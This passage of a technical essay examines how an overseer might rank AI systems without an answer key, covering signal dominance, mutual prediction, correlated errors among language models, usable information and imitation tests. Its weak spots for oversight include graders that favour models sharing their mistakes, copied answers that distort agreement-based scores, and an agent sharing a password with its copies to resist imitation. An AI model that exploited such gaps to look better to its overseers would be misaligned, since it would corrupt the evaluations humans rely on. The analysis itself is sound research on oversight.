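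Dominance does not imply refinement, but in 1978 the economists Green and Stokey proved that whenever one table dominates another, two agents could have those tables and also be linked by refinement. For example, A might see the clerk's dice as well as its own signal. The dice are unrelated to the compound, so A's information is exactly as useful as before for any decision about it. But A now predicts the clerk's answer 100% of the time instead of 87.5%, while someone who has only the clerk's answer still predicts A's answer 87.5% of the time. Mutual prediction now ranks the two correctly, but only because A can see dice that are irrelevant to the question.

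With more than two agents, it may be impossible to arrange the signals so that every dominant source is a refinement of the sources it dominates. Brooks and colleagues show this with a yes/no question and four sources in a diamond, where Top dominates Left and Right, and both of those dominate Bottom. To see why no such arrangement exists for the tables they choose, suppose one did, and consider the cases in which Bottom gives yes a probability of 1/6.

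- In these cases Left also gives yes a probability of 1/6. Top is certain of yes only when Left is, so Top is not certain of yes.
- In some of the same cases Right gives yes a probability of 2/3. Top's beliefs must then average 2/3. Apart from certainty, every belief Top can hold is below 2/3, so Top must sometimes be certain of yes.

These conclusions contradict each other. The argument still works if each dominant source has to know only the beliefs of the sources below it, not everything they observe. So in a group of four AI systems with these tables, at least one system would know more about the question than another without always knowing what the other believed.

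Brooks and colleagues prove that refinement is always achievable when the diagram of what ranks directly above what contains no loops, as in a simple chain such as A, B and C. They show only that a suitable link could exist, but an overseer with two particular systems has to take the link those systems actually have.

Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024), in *Comparisons of Signals*, describe a stronger form of dominance, in which one signal is at least as valuable as another whatever decision someone faces and whatever other signals they have. The condition for this, called *reveal-or-refine*, is that each time the better signal arrives, it reveals either the state or what the other signal was. Whitmeyer and Williams (2024), in *Dynamic Signals*, extend the condition to decisions made over time.

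Ordinary dominance is weaker because it compares each signal on its own. *Robust Forecast Aggregation* (Arieli, Babichenko and Smorodinsky, 2018) gives an example in which two experts receive signals that are worthless separately but settle the question together. For instance, each expert might see one of two coins when the question is whether the coins match. A, which is right 90% of the time, dominates either expert, but an overseer who has already heard from one expert should consult the other instead of A.

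Even an agent that satisfies the reveal-or-refine condition isn't guaranteed to win at mutual prediction. An infallible agent satisfies it by always revealing the state. But if its opponent, B, is right 80% of the time, each correctly predicts the other's answer 80% of the time, and they tie. So mutual prediction can fail to detect even the strongest advantage an agent could have. To win reliably, an agent has to satisfy the "refine" half of the condition.

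The literature sometimes blurs this distinction. Arieli and colleagues call two experts "Blackwell-ordered" if one sees the other's signal and possibly more, and they describe this as equivalent to Blackwell's notion. Green and Stokey's result justifies that equivalence only if one may choose how the experts' signals are related, which isn't possible for a given pair. For example, if A and B make unrelated errors, Blackwell's definition orders them but Arieli and colleagues' definition doesn't.

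### What probabilities can add

Agents give the overseer more information when they report probabilities instead of yes or no. In *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, Tang and Zhang (2026) determine dominance from the distribution of each expert's forecasts, without considering how the experts are linked. In one of their examples, an expert gives an event a probability of 0.3 in two of three equally likely situations and 0.7 in the third. A second expert dominates the first by telling the first two situations apart, giving 0.1 in one and 0.5 in the other.

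This works because Tang and Zhang assume that all forecasts are calibrated. An overseer who doesn't know the outcomes can't check calibration, and an agent that claimed to be 99% sure of every answer would appear to dominate both A and B.

Two agents' forecasts satisfy a relation that Brooks and colleagues call the belief martingale if A's probabilities average to p on the questions where B reports probability p. The relation holds when the clerk says yes and reports 80%, because A's forecasts on those questions also average 80%. It fails in the other direction, because when A reports 90%, the clerk's forecasts average only 72.5%. The relation can therefore be used to distinguish two agents that predict each other's answers equally well.

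This check also has flaws. If A's and B's errors are unrelated, A's forecasts average 69% when B reports 80%, so A fails the check even though it dominates B. And an agent could pass by copying B's probability and adding or subtracting ten points based on a coin toss, which adds no information.

### Copied mistakes

Scoring answers against a third agent avoids the problems with noise and coin tosses, but it requires the third agent's errors to be unrelated to those of the agents being compared. Suppose that C now copies B's answers but flips 10% of them. C is right 74% of the time, because 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. A's errors are still unrelated to B's.

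C's answer now shares 0.53 bits with B's and only 0.11 with A's. An overseer who used C as the reference would conclude that B's answer was far more informative than A's. A also comes last if all three agents score each other.

| Agent | Actually right | Total score (bits) | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0.282 | 74% |
| B | 80% | 0.704 | 100% |
| C | 74% | 0.640 | 90% |

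The last column applies the earlier formula for recovering three agents' accuracies from their agreement rates. The results look reasonable, but they measure how often each agent matches B's answers instead of the true state. This happens because the formula measures accuracy against whatever accounts for all the agreement among the agents. C agrees with A only because it copies B, so B's answers account for that agreement better than the state does.

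B can overtake A even if C copies only some of B's answers. Suppose C copies B on some questions and answers the rest by itself, with 70% accuracy and unrelated errors. B overtakes A once C copies B's answers to more than 2 in 15 questions.

Larger groups offer a partial check. If four agents have unrelated errors, then for any two of them, twice their agreement rate minus one is the product of two numbers, one for each agent. Multiplying this quantity for A and B by the quantity for C and D must then give the same result as pairing A with C and B with D, or A with D and B with C. If C copies B, the last product will be too large. The overseer can tell that something is wrong, but not whether B and C share mistakes or A and D do.

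If every agent shares the same mistake, no such check can help. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) uses the term *shared-error floor* for the probability that a whole panel agrees on one wrong answer, since no measure of agreement can detect these errors. Adding agents doesn't necessarily lower the floor by much. The second theorem of Qiu and colleagues assumes that a large pool's beliefs are independent draws from one population, but a whole population can have the same misconception. Under that theorem, honest reporting would still be rewarded, and the agents would report the misconception.

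Questions that are merely hard distort the ranking less than trick questions do. Suppose the agents' errors are unrelated among questions of equal difficulty, and C does at least as well as guessing at every level of difficulty. If A is at least as accurate as B at every level, A will agree with C at least as often as B does. The order can reverse on trick questions, where C is usually wrong, because a more accurate agent agrees with C less often on them.

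### How often language models share mistakes

Language models train on much of the same text, so they could plausibly share misconceptions without copying each other directly. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

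| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the first leaderboard and 97.5% of pairs on the second agreed more often than the random rate. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, which is closer agreement than C reached by copying B. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the Google and Writer models.

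Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. This makes it harder for an overseer to find independent references among the strongest systems.

The random baseline assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is rarely true. Part of the excess agreement may come from badly written questions or from a single plausible wrong option. This makes little difference to a ranking without ground truth, because when two models choose the same wrong option, each answer counts in the other model's favor whatever the reason.

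Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for accuracy, since two accurate models agree often just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two unrelated models with the same accuracies would reach if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. The observed agreement uses the probability each model gives to every option. If we count only the final answers, A and B score 0 in the running example, while B and its copy C score 0.72.

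Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend.

They also tested how similarity affects grading by having nine models mark other models' written answers to 8,707 questions without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked a small model from its own family as 71% correct and a large Llama model as 67% correct. This reversed their order on the multiple-choice version of the test, where the small Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%, as in the example with B and C.

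The models in both 2025 studies are now old. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, examined 38 models, including more recent ones such as GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks, with five answers per question. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how tempting each wrong option was, and counted only the shared mistakes beyond what this would predict. They judged how alike two models' writing was by how well a compression program could exploit patterns common to both. On a scale where 0 is chance, the excess was 0.167 for the pairs whose writing was most alike and 0.086 for the pairs whose writing was least alike. Choosing models that write differently therefore seems to reduce the excess but doesn't eliminate it, and some of what remains may still reflect questions that are hard for every model.

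Other results show how little a second model can add. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different small models on estimation questions had a correlation of 0.59. At that correlation, 30 estimates from different models give as much information as 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.59), or about 1.65, independent ones. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within the same provider.

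*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model on 568 forecasting questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical range for people is 0.1 to 0.3. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research on other questions. Even forecasters who reason separately will have correlated errors when an event surprises them all.

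The evidence is mixed. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), a Claude model's deviations on 62 tasks correlated at only 0.12 with a Gemini model's, while those of several other models correlated with each other at 0.90 on average. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared some confident mistakes, but the result of one comparison, based on only 12 shared errors, was not statistically significant.

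Shared difficulty may also account for much of the pattern. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) tested models in the card game Hanabi, where players must work out what their teammates believe. A calculation based only on each model's accuracy and how hard each teammate was to read predicted joint errors at 3.8 to 11.2 times the rate for unrelated errors. On multiple-choice tests, two models that both favour the letter A would also seem to share mistakes without sharing any belief about the subject. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for groups of questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Beyond differences in overall skill, the largest pattern was a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

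These findings suggest that assuming models' errors are unrelated is a poor default, but they don't give an overseer a single correction that works everywhere. For example, Claude and Gemini models had a correlation of 0.74 on the forecasting questions and 0.12 on the 62 tasks. Nearly all these measurements also used an answer key or known outcomes, which the overseer doesn't have for the questions that matter.

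### Why only approximate dominance can be tested

The overseer could avoid these problems by testing for dominance directly on practice questions with known answers. But sampling error can make the exact test give the wrong result, even when there are only two states.

Take two agents that are both right 80% of the time in either state, so that each dominates the other. The overseer tries each agent on 100 questions whose answer is yes and 100 whose answer is no, and might well get these results:

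| Agent | Right when the answer is yes | Right when the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| First | 82% | 77% |
| Second | 79% | 81% |

All four figures are within one standard error (4 points) of 80%. But in these tables a yes is stronger evidence from the second agent than from the first (odds of 4.2 to 1 compared with 3.6 to 1), while a no is stronger evidence from the first (4.3 to 1 compared with 3.9 to 1). Under the exact test, the two agents are therefore incomparable, even though they are identical. More questions would shrink the differences but almost never remove them.

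Deficiency gives a more sensible result. The best garbling of the first agent's answers comes within 0.025 of the second's table, and the best garbling of the second's answers comes within 0.016 of the first's. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error, so the overseer has no evidence that either agent has information the other lacks.

A small deficiency also limits what a user can lose. As *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) explains, if payoffs range from 0 to 1, the user of a source with a deficiency of 0.025 can always get an expected payoff within 0.025 of the other source's, in every state. But the tolerances add up. If A can match B to within 0.03 and B can match C to within 0.03, A is only guaranteed to match C to within 0.06. In a long list of systems, each approximately as good as the next, the first may therefore be much worse than the last.

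Other versions of deficiency measure the shortfall in bits and give more weight to more likely states. *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) proves that a shortfall of ε bits can raise the expected loss by at most √(ε ln 2 / 2) times the largest possible loss. A shortfall of 0.01 bits therefore adds at most about 6% of the largest loss, which may be acceptable when choosing a restaurant but not when approving a drug. Rauh and colleagues mention another measure, unique information, which also depends on how likely each state is. To use it, an overseer would have to know how common each answer was among both the practice questions and the questions that matter.

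*Weighted Garbling* (2024) loosens the order itself. With finitely many signals, one source ranks above another if the range of beliefs it can produce contains the other's. Y from the previous section can produce beliefs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and X can produce 0.2 and 0.8, so Y ranks above X. A linear program measures how far this ranking is from true dominance. For X and Y the result is 1.2, so X's answer can improve a decision by at most 1.2 times as much as Y's. The looser order still can't rank the two identical agents from their estimated tables, because neither agent's range of beliefs contains the other's.

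Even approximate tests require simplifying written answers. A table would need a column for every possible answer, and most answers would appear only once in any sample. The overseer would have to group the answers, for instance into those that recommend approval and those that don't, and would then be testing for dominance between the grouped answers instead of the originals. Grouping is a garbling, so a system could lose its advantage if the useful information in its answers lay in details that the grouping discarded.

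## Whether knowing more means being able to predict

The decision-makers in Blackwell's theory calculate every probability instantly and correctly. Real agents don't, and two of them can work out very different things from the same observation. This complicates inferring knowledge from prediction, because an agent may be unable to predict another that has the same information and may be bad at predicting one that knows less.

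### Two agents and one number

Suppose two agents see the same 2,048-bit number (about 617 digits), which is the product of two primes of similar size. One agent, the keyholder, also knows the primes, while the other, the outsider, doesn't. If both are asked for the smaller prime, the keyholder can give it immediately. The outsider has to find it among about 10³⁰⁵ primes of roughly the right size, and knows no method that would do so in a lifetime.

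In Blackwell's order, the outsider's and the keyholder's signals are equally informative. A number has only one factorisation into primes, so the product determines both primes. A rule that lists the factors of every possible product would turn the outsider's signal into the keyholder's. The rule uses no information about the state beyond the signal, so it counts as a garbling, however long it would take to apply. Dropping the primes from the keyholder's signal gives the outsider's. Shannon's measure gives the same result, because anyone who has seen the product has zero bits of uncertainty left about the smaller prime.

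Mutual prediction handles this case better than the theory meant to justify it. The keyholder can predict that the outsider will say "I don't know", but the outsider can't predict the keyholder's answer at all. Mutual prediction therefore ranks the keyholder higher, and most people would agree that the keyholder knows more.

The same thing happens outside cryptography. AlphaZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learned by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, point out that it learned almost nothing by the measures of standard information theory, since the rules and the training procedure are both short. In this sense, someone who has just read the rules of chess has all the information AlphaZero has about the best move.

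### Whether factoring is still hard

The example relies on the factoring assumption that no practical program on an ordinary computer can factor products of two large random primes, except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved this. A large enough quantum computer would make the assumption irrelevant, because it could factor these products efficiently using a method Peter Shor published in 1994.

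The public record for factoring large numbers was broken twice in September 2026. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the factors of an 896-bit challenge number, which Weis found with Anthropic's model Claude on 19 September. The previous record was 16 days old, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), which adds that 2,048-bit numbers remain out of reach of ordinary computers. By the usual estimate for the number field sieve, the best published method, factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one. In November, AI agents found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit numbers, but it does not threaten 2,048-bit numbers (Kovacs, 2026, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*).

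A week of rumours followed about RSA, an encryption scheme that uses such products as public keys. Tangermann (2026), in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab*, describes how Germany's cybersecurity agency came to review claims that someone had broken the 2,048-bit version. On 2 December, US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, quote the agencies as seeing no "immediate and widespread threat".

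Outsiders had to guess what the discoveries were from the advice that the National Security Agency (NSA) issued alongside the announcement. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) notes that the NSA's list of algorithms to look for includes the common 256-bit elliptic curves but not RSA, which is a different kind of cryptography. This suggests that factoring 2,048-bit numbers is still impractical. Steve Bellovin, in SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026), takes this to suggest that AI has made no progress on factoring, which is too strong given the November result. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), had told people to assume that RSA was affected too. He later told them to follow the NSA's guidelines instead, according to *Pointers to cryptographic analysis* (Shostack,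 2026).

So at the start of December 2026 there is no public evidence that anyone can factor 2,048-bit numbers of this kind with an ordinary computer. If someone could, the example might still work with a longer number, or with a different function that is easy to compute and hard to reverse (a *one-way function*). It would fail completely only if no one-way functions existed.

### Usable information

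Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, changed Shannon's measure to allow for limited observers. They start with a set of prediction rules, V, that the observer is able to use. Each rule takes what the observer has seen, x, and returns a probability for every possible value of the target, Y. The observer's remaining uncertainty is the lowest average log loss that any rule in V achieves:

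H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f[x](y)

*V-information*, or usable information, is the reduction in uncertainty from seeing X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

The set V must allow the observer to ignore X, so usable information can't be negative. If V contains every possible rule, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The eight-state example shows the effect of limiting the observer's prediction rules. A reports the exact number from 1 to 8, and D reports only whether it is odd or even. The observer can use only cutoff rules, which make one forecast for values up to some cutoff and another for values above it. The best such rule for predicting D's answer from A's number separates 1 from the rest (separating 8 works equally well). It forecasts odd with certainty for 1, and gives even a slightly higher probability than odd for 2 to 8.

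| Seen | Predicted | Any rule allowed (bits) | Cutoff rules only (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's number | D's answer | 1 | 0.14 |
| D's answer | A's number | 1 | 1 |

Computation can increase usable information. If someone rearranges the numbers so that 1, 3, 5 and 7 come before 2, 4, 6 and 8, a cutoff in the middle separates odd from even, and A's number provides the full bit. The rearrangement adds no information by Shannon's measure. Xu and colleagues make the same point with encrypted messages. A coded message contains the same Shannon information as the original, but a reader who can't decode it learns almost nothing from it until someone else decodes it. The data processing inequality, on which the scoring methods rely, therefore fails for limited observers.

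Usable information can also differ by direction, as in the table. Xu and colleagues (2020) trace the largest differences to one-way functions. For example, anyone can multiply two primes, but the product provides hardly any usable information about them. They write as if this holds for every one-way function, but the difference can be smaller, because a function can be hard to reverse completely even when half of its input is easy to recover from its output.

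This asymmetry can break the tie that arises when the overseer scores each agent by how much it improves on a blind guess, but it may put the wrong agent ahead. If A and D were both limited to cutoff rules, D would improve on a blind guess by 1 bit and A by 0.14 bits, although A's information dominates D's.

The AI scoring methods already measure something close to usable information. For each answer, Qiu and colleagues compute a difference in log probability, which has the same form as *pointwise* V-information, the version for a single case. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026), which applies the framework, notes that this quantity can be negative when the observer would have done better to ignore the input. Qiu and colleagues depart from the definition mainly by using the probabilities from one prompted model instead of the best rule in V. Their scores therefore depend on what that model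 can infer from an answer, and an argument too advanced for it to follow would score about the same as noise.

Limiting the rules makes the measure easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks as the sample grows. Such a bound is harder to obtain for Shannon's measure when answers are long. The bound has one term for how varied the rules in V are and another for chance. With forecasts between 1/3 and 2/3, as in the running example, the chance term alone is about 0.25 bits for 1,000 questions at 90% confidence. That is several times A's 0.033-bit lead over B in information about C's answer. The actual error will usually be much smaller than the bound.

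Finzi and colleagues go further and separate what a limited observer can learn from what will always look random to it. They call the learnable part *epiplexity*, and define it as the information in the model that gives the shortest description of the data within the observer's limits. A rough way to measure it is to train a neural network on the data, plot its loss over time and take the area between the curve and its final level. The area is small for randomly shuffled pixels, despite their high entropy, and for highly repetitive code, because the network has little to learn from either. It is larger for pictures of animals.

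Epiplexity comes closer to what Flint wanted for his robot vacuum cleaner, since a theory worked out from recordings can count as adding something to them. But it measures data and does not compare two agents, and Finzi and colleagues stress that a high value doesn't guarantee that the data will be useful for any particular task.

### What an order for limited agents would need

Dominance can also fail when the user is limited in how they can use an answer. Someone restricted to cutoff rules who hears A's number can judge whether it is odd or even with at most 62.5% accuracy, but with D's answer they would always be right. They can always judge whether the number is above 4 from A's answer, while D's answer is useless for this. A and D are therefore incomparable for this person, even though D's answer is a garbling of A's.

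Repairing the order would mean limiting the effort that can go into both garbling a signal and using it. B's signal would rank at or below A's if someone could turn A's signal into B's within the limit. The easy half of Blackwell's theorem can then fail, because it relies on a user with A's signal being able to produce B's and act on it, and both steps take effort. If the limit is an hour for each, the two steps together may take two hours, which would leave a user with only one hour worse off with A's signal than with B's.

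Theorists usually avoid this by allowing any program whose running time grows no faster than some power of the problem's length. Running two such programs one after the other still meets the condition. But the order then describes only how agents compare as problems get longer. It can't rank two agents on a single 2,048-bit number, because a short program exists that prints that number's factors, even if nobody knows which program it is.

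It should also be enough that no user within the limit can tell the garbled signal from B's, without requiring an exact match. The linear program that tests for dominance ignores all this, since it accepts any garbling, however hard it is to compute. The converse half of the theorem looks even harder to prove under the limit, because the garbler in Börgers's proof finds an equilibrium of a game, and nothing guarantees that a limited garbler could find or carry out that strategy.

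The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985) proposed in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that a conversation conveys no knowledge if the listener could have efficiently produced an indistinguishable one alone. By this standard, telling the outsider the two primes conveys knowledge, although it conveys no Shannon information. The standard tests whether a message adds knowledge, but it doesn't rank agents by usefulness. V-information gives a number for one target and one set of rules, so it doesn't rank agents across every decision either. Nobody seems to have proved a full counterpart of Blackwell's equivalence for limited agents.

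### Predicting a stronger player

Even without such an order, a simpler argument connects prediction with ability. If a chess player could predict what a grandmaster would do in every position, the player could make those moves and play as well as the grandmaster. So anyone who plays worse must sometimes fail to predict the grandmaster's moves. AI safety researchers call this *Vinge's principle*, after the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. It applies only to the moves, and a beginner can still confidently predict that the grandmaster will win.

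For questions with right answers, the argument gives an exact limit. Let the stronger agent be right on a share s of questions, and let w be the best the weaker agent can do. If the weaker agent correctly predicts the stronger one's answer on a share m, it could give those predictions as its own answers. It would then be right on at least s + m − 1 of the questions. This can't be more than w, so

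m ≤ 1 − (s − w)

C is right 70% of the time and A 90%, so C can predict at most 80% of A's answers. If their errors are unrelated, C predicts 66%. An agent that is right 80% of the time can reach the limit of 80% against an infallible agent by always predicting its own answer. The limit hardly matters when the two agents are close in ability. An agent that is right 80% of the time might predict 99% of the answers of one that is right 81% of the time.

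The same calculation sets no limit on how well the stronger agent can predict the weaker one. The stronger agent would do no better by copying its predictions of the weaker agent's answers, so it could predict all of those answers or none of them without contradiction. Mutual prediction needs the stronger agent to predict the weaker one well, so Vinge's principle supports only half of the inference.

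The post *more on predicting agents* treats relative intelligence as the ability of one agent to predict another, and illustrates this with a small model. An agent acts according to a polynomial, and the predictor can represent polynomials up to some degree. A predictor that can handle cubics can represent an agent that follows a straight line, but a predictor limited to straight lines can't represent an agent that follows a cubic. This asymmetry is built into the model, because straight lines are defined as a special case of cubics.

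Even here, the stronger predictor needs enough observations. Two points determine a straight line, so a predictor limited to lines can identify the straight-line agent's path after two moves. Infinitely many cubics pass through the same two points, so the cubic predictor needs four moves to be sure, unless it favors simple curves. An agent that shares another's limitations can therefore predict it sooner than a more capable agent can.

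Readers of the post raised two objections. The first is the familiar problem of noise, since by this definition nothing would be smarter than a random number generator. Good players sometimes randomise on purpose, as in rock-paper-scissors, and an agent without true randomness can use computing power to generate numbers that its rivals can't predict. The second is that predicting a strategy is different from believing in it. Alice may predict perfectly what Bob will do and still prefer her own, worse plan. So an agent that can predict a stronger one could play equally well, but it may not.

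### Intelligence as successful imitation

*What is Intelligence?* (Mitropolsky, 2026), from Tomaso Poggio's laboratory at MIT, defines intelligence by imitation instead of prediction. It generalises Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human. In the generalised test, an instance of B talks with a partner that is another B half the time and an A pretending to be a B the other half. A counts as at least as intelligent as B if B can guess which it is talking to with a success rate of no more than 1/2 + ε, for some small ε.

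This solves the problem of noise, because an imitator only has to match the pattern of another agent's answers. In the earlier example, the laboratory with the perfect test can imitate the one with the worthless test by tossing coins. When the worthless one pretends to be perfect, its best strategy is to report "negative" every time, because only 10% of patients have the disease. Over 20 patients this matches the true results with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%, so a perfect laboratory can distinguish the imitation from true results 94% of the time. This method therefore ranks the two laboratories correctly, whereas the pairwise prediction rule of Qiu and colleagues favoured the worthless test.

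If every instance makes its own unrelated errors, imitation works much like garbling. A can imitate B by flipping 12.5% of its answers, as the clerk did. But B can't imitate A, because it agrees with A on only 74% of questions, while another instance of A would agree on 82%.

AI systems often make related errors. Two copies of the same model may make the same mistakes and agree on nearly everything. A could not match that level of agreement with B without knowing B's particular mistakes, so B would soon unmask A, and A would unmask B in the same way. Neither would be at least as intelligent as the other, even though A's information dominates B's. The definition allows this outcome, although Mitropolsky writes that any two agents are comparable. An agent could also make itself impossible to imitate without becoming more intelligent, such as by sharing a password with all its copies.

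The definition doesn't automatically produce a consistent ranking either. If A can imitate B and B can imitate C, A may still fail to imitate C, because C judges that test. Mitropolsky gives an informal proof that the ranking is consistent for a special class of agents, in a version of the test that lets the judge consult a fresh copy of itself. These agents must sometimes ask their partner to imitate a third agent, and must respond to such requests the same way whatever came before.

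In the proof, B acts as the judge and asks its partner to imitate C. If the partner is A, its imitation must look the same to B as B's own, or B would have caught A. If C could see a difference between the two imitations, B could find it too, by asking a fresh copy of itself to play C and showing it both conversations. So C can't tell A's imitation from B's, and since C can't tell B's imitation from the real C, A's passes too. Mitropolsky acknowledges that the argument assumes agents will actually do what they could do. It also leaves aside how the small ε in each comparison adds up. When the post appeared in March 2026, the laboratory had begun testing leading AI models against one another but had no results to report.

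### The curse of knowledge

Imitation and mutual prediction both require the more knowledgeable agent to set aside what it knows, which people find hard. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, noted that economists routinely assume better-informed people can reproduce the judgments of less-informed ones, and tested this assumption.

One group of students estimated companies' 1980 earnings from earlier data. Others, who had seen the actual earnings, then predicted the first group's average estimates. Although they were paid more for accuracy, their predictions were biased towards the true figures, so knowing the answer made them worse at this task. When informed people traded assets whose value depended on the first group's estimates, the bias fell by about half.

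Practical skill can also make people worse at predicting. In *The Curse of Expertise*, Hinds (1999) asked people with different amounts of experience to predict how long beginners would take over a complex task. Those with more expertise made worse predictions and resisted attempts to correct them. Hinds suggested that people with intermediate expertise may be the best judges of beginners. If so, ranking people by how well they predict beginners' performance would put intermediates above experts.

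The curse does little harm when the less-informed agent is usually right. In the running example, A's best prediction of B's answer is A's own answer, so A loses no accuracy by failing to set it aside. The curse matters on questions that most people get wrong in the same way, such as which US state is closest to Africa. These are also the questions where mutual prediction most depends on the expert predicting the mistake. The curse is not universal, since the respondents who solved the taxi puzzle did predict the common error.

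### Whether strong programs can play weak ones

A chess program can play very well without being good at predicting people's moves. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, found that ordinary engines, which play far better than any human, were much worse at predicting amateurs' moves than a program trained on amateurs' games. The engines had never learned which moves weaker players find tempting. Versions of the other program trained on players of a particular level did best at predicting players near that level.

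Language models have trouble imitating weaker students, even though their training data includes a great deal of writing by people who are wrong. Teachers and test designers would like to use the models as artificial students, and several studies have tried it. In *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students' Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave 11 models 489 questions from a US national school test. Without special instructions, the strong models outperformed the average student in every grade tested. Asking the models to answer like a student in a given grade changed their scores, but no combination of model and instruction matched the average student across all subjects and grades. In *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025) found that even OpenAI's reasoning model o1 struggled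 to play a student who is bad at mathematics.

More capable models can be worse at predicting how difficult people will find a question. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 20 models' estimates of question difficulty with how difficult the questions actually were for people. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and high-performing models often gave poor estimates. The models' estimates tended to agree with one another rather than with the students' results.

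*Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) reports more success with simulated classrooms, in which one model plays many students of different abilities. The difficulty of mathematics questions for the simulated students correlated with their difficulty for real students, at 0.75 to 0.82 depending on the grade. But models that were weaker at mathematics gave better predictions than stronger ones. Mutual prediction requires predicting one student's answer to one question, which is harder than predicting a classroom average.

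A system can match another's accuracy and become worse at predicting its answers. Suppose A matches B's accuracy by flipping 12.5% of its own answers. If their errors are unrelated, A then agrees with B on 68% of questions, down from 74% before the flips. Similarly, a model told to act like a weak student can get more questions wrong while predicting the student's answers less accurately.

All these models are older than the best ones available in December 2026, and newer systems may be better at playing a role. The results are still evidence against assuming that the skill automatically improves as models become more capable.

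### Whether a model predicts itself best

If ability mattered most for prediction, a strong model should predict a weaker one better than the weaker one predicts itself. Binder and colleagues tested this in *Looking Inward* (2024). They trained each model to predict features of its own replies to hypothetical questions, such as whether the reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained other models on the same records of that model's behaviour.

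The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did. Llama 70B, a model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model from OpenAI, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions changed to match. They found the advantage on simple tasks but could not reproduce it on more complex ones.

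They interpreted the result as introspection, meaning that a model has some access to its own workings that outsiders lack. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) offers another explanation. Two models trained on different data differ in many ways, and one may predict itself better simply because the other is so different. To control for this, the study compared each of 21 models with others that had nearly the same knowledge of language. A model's stated judgments about sentences matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than they matched the probabilities given by a near-identical model.

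Later evidence partly supports Binder. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what was happening inside a model. A model generally learned to describe itself better than a different model learned to describe it, even when the other model was much more capable. Much of the 2026 research cited in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) instead tests whether a model can detect when researchers interfere with its internal activity. A model could detect this interference and still be unable to predict its own answers.

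For ranking, it doesn't matter much whether the advantage comes from introspection or resemblance. In both cases, a weaker model can predict a third model better than a stronger one can, provided the weaker model is more like the third. Suppose an overseer asks a large model and a small one to predict another small model from the same family as the small predictor. If the small predictor does better, that may be entirely because it resembles the model it is predicting.

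## How such rankings fare in tests on language models

Researchers can check a ranking made without ground truth by using questions whose answers they know. They rank the models without using the answers, then check whether the ranking matches accuracy or another known quality, such as which models were told to lie. Success on these questions doesn't guarantee success on questions nobody can answer, but a method that fails on them is unlikely to do better on harder ones.

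### Accuracy and size

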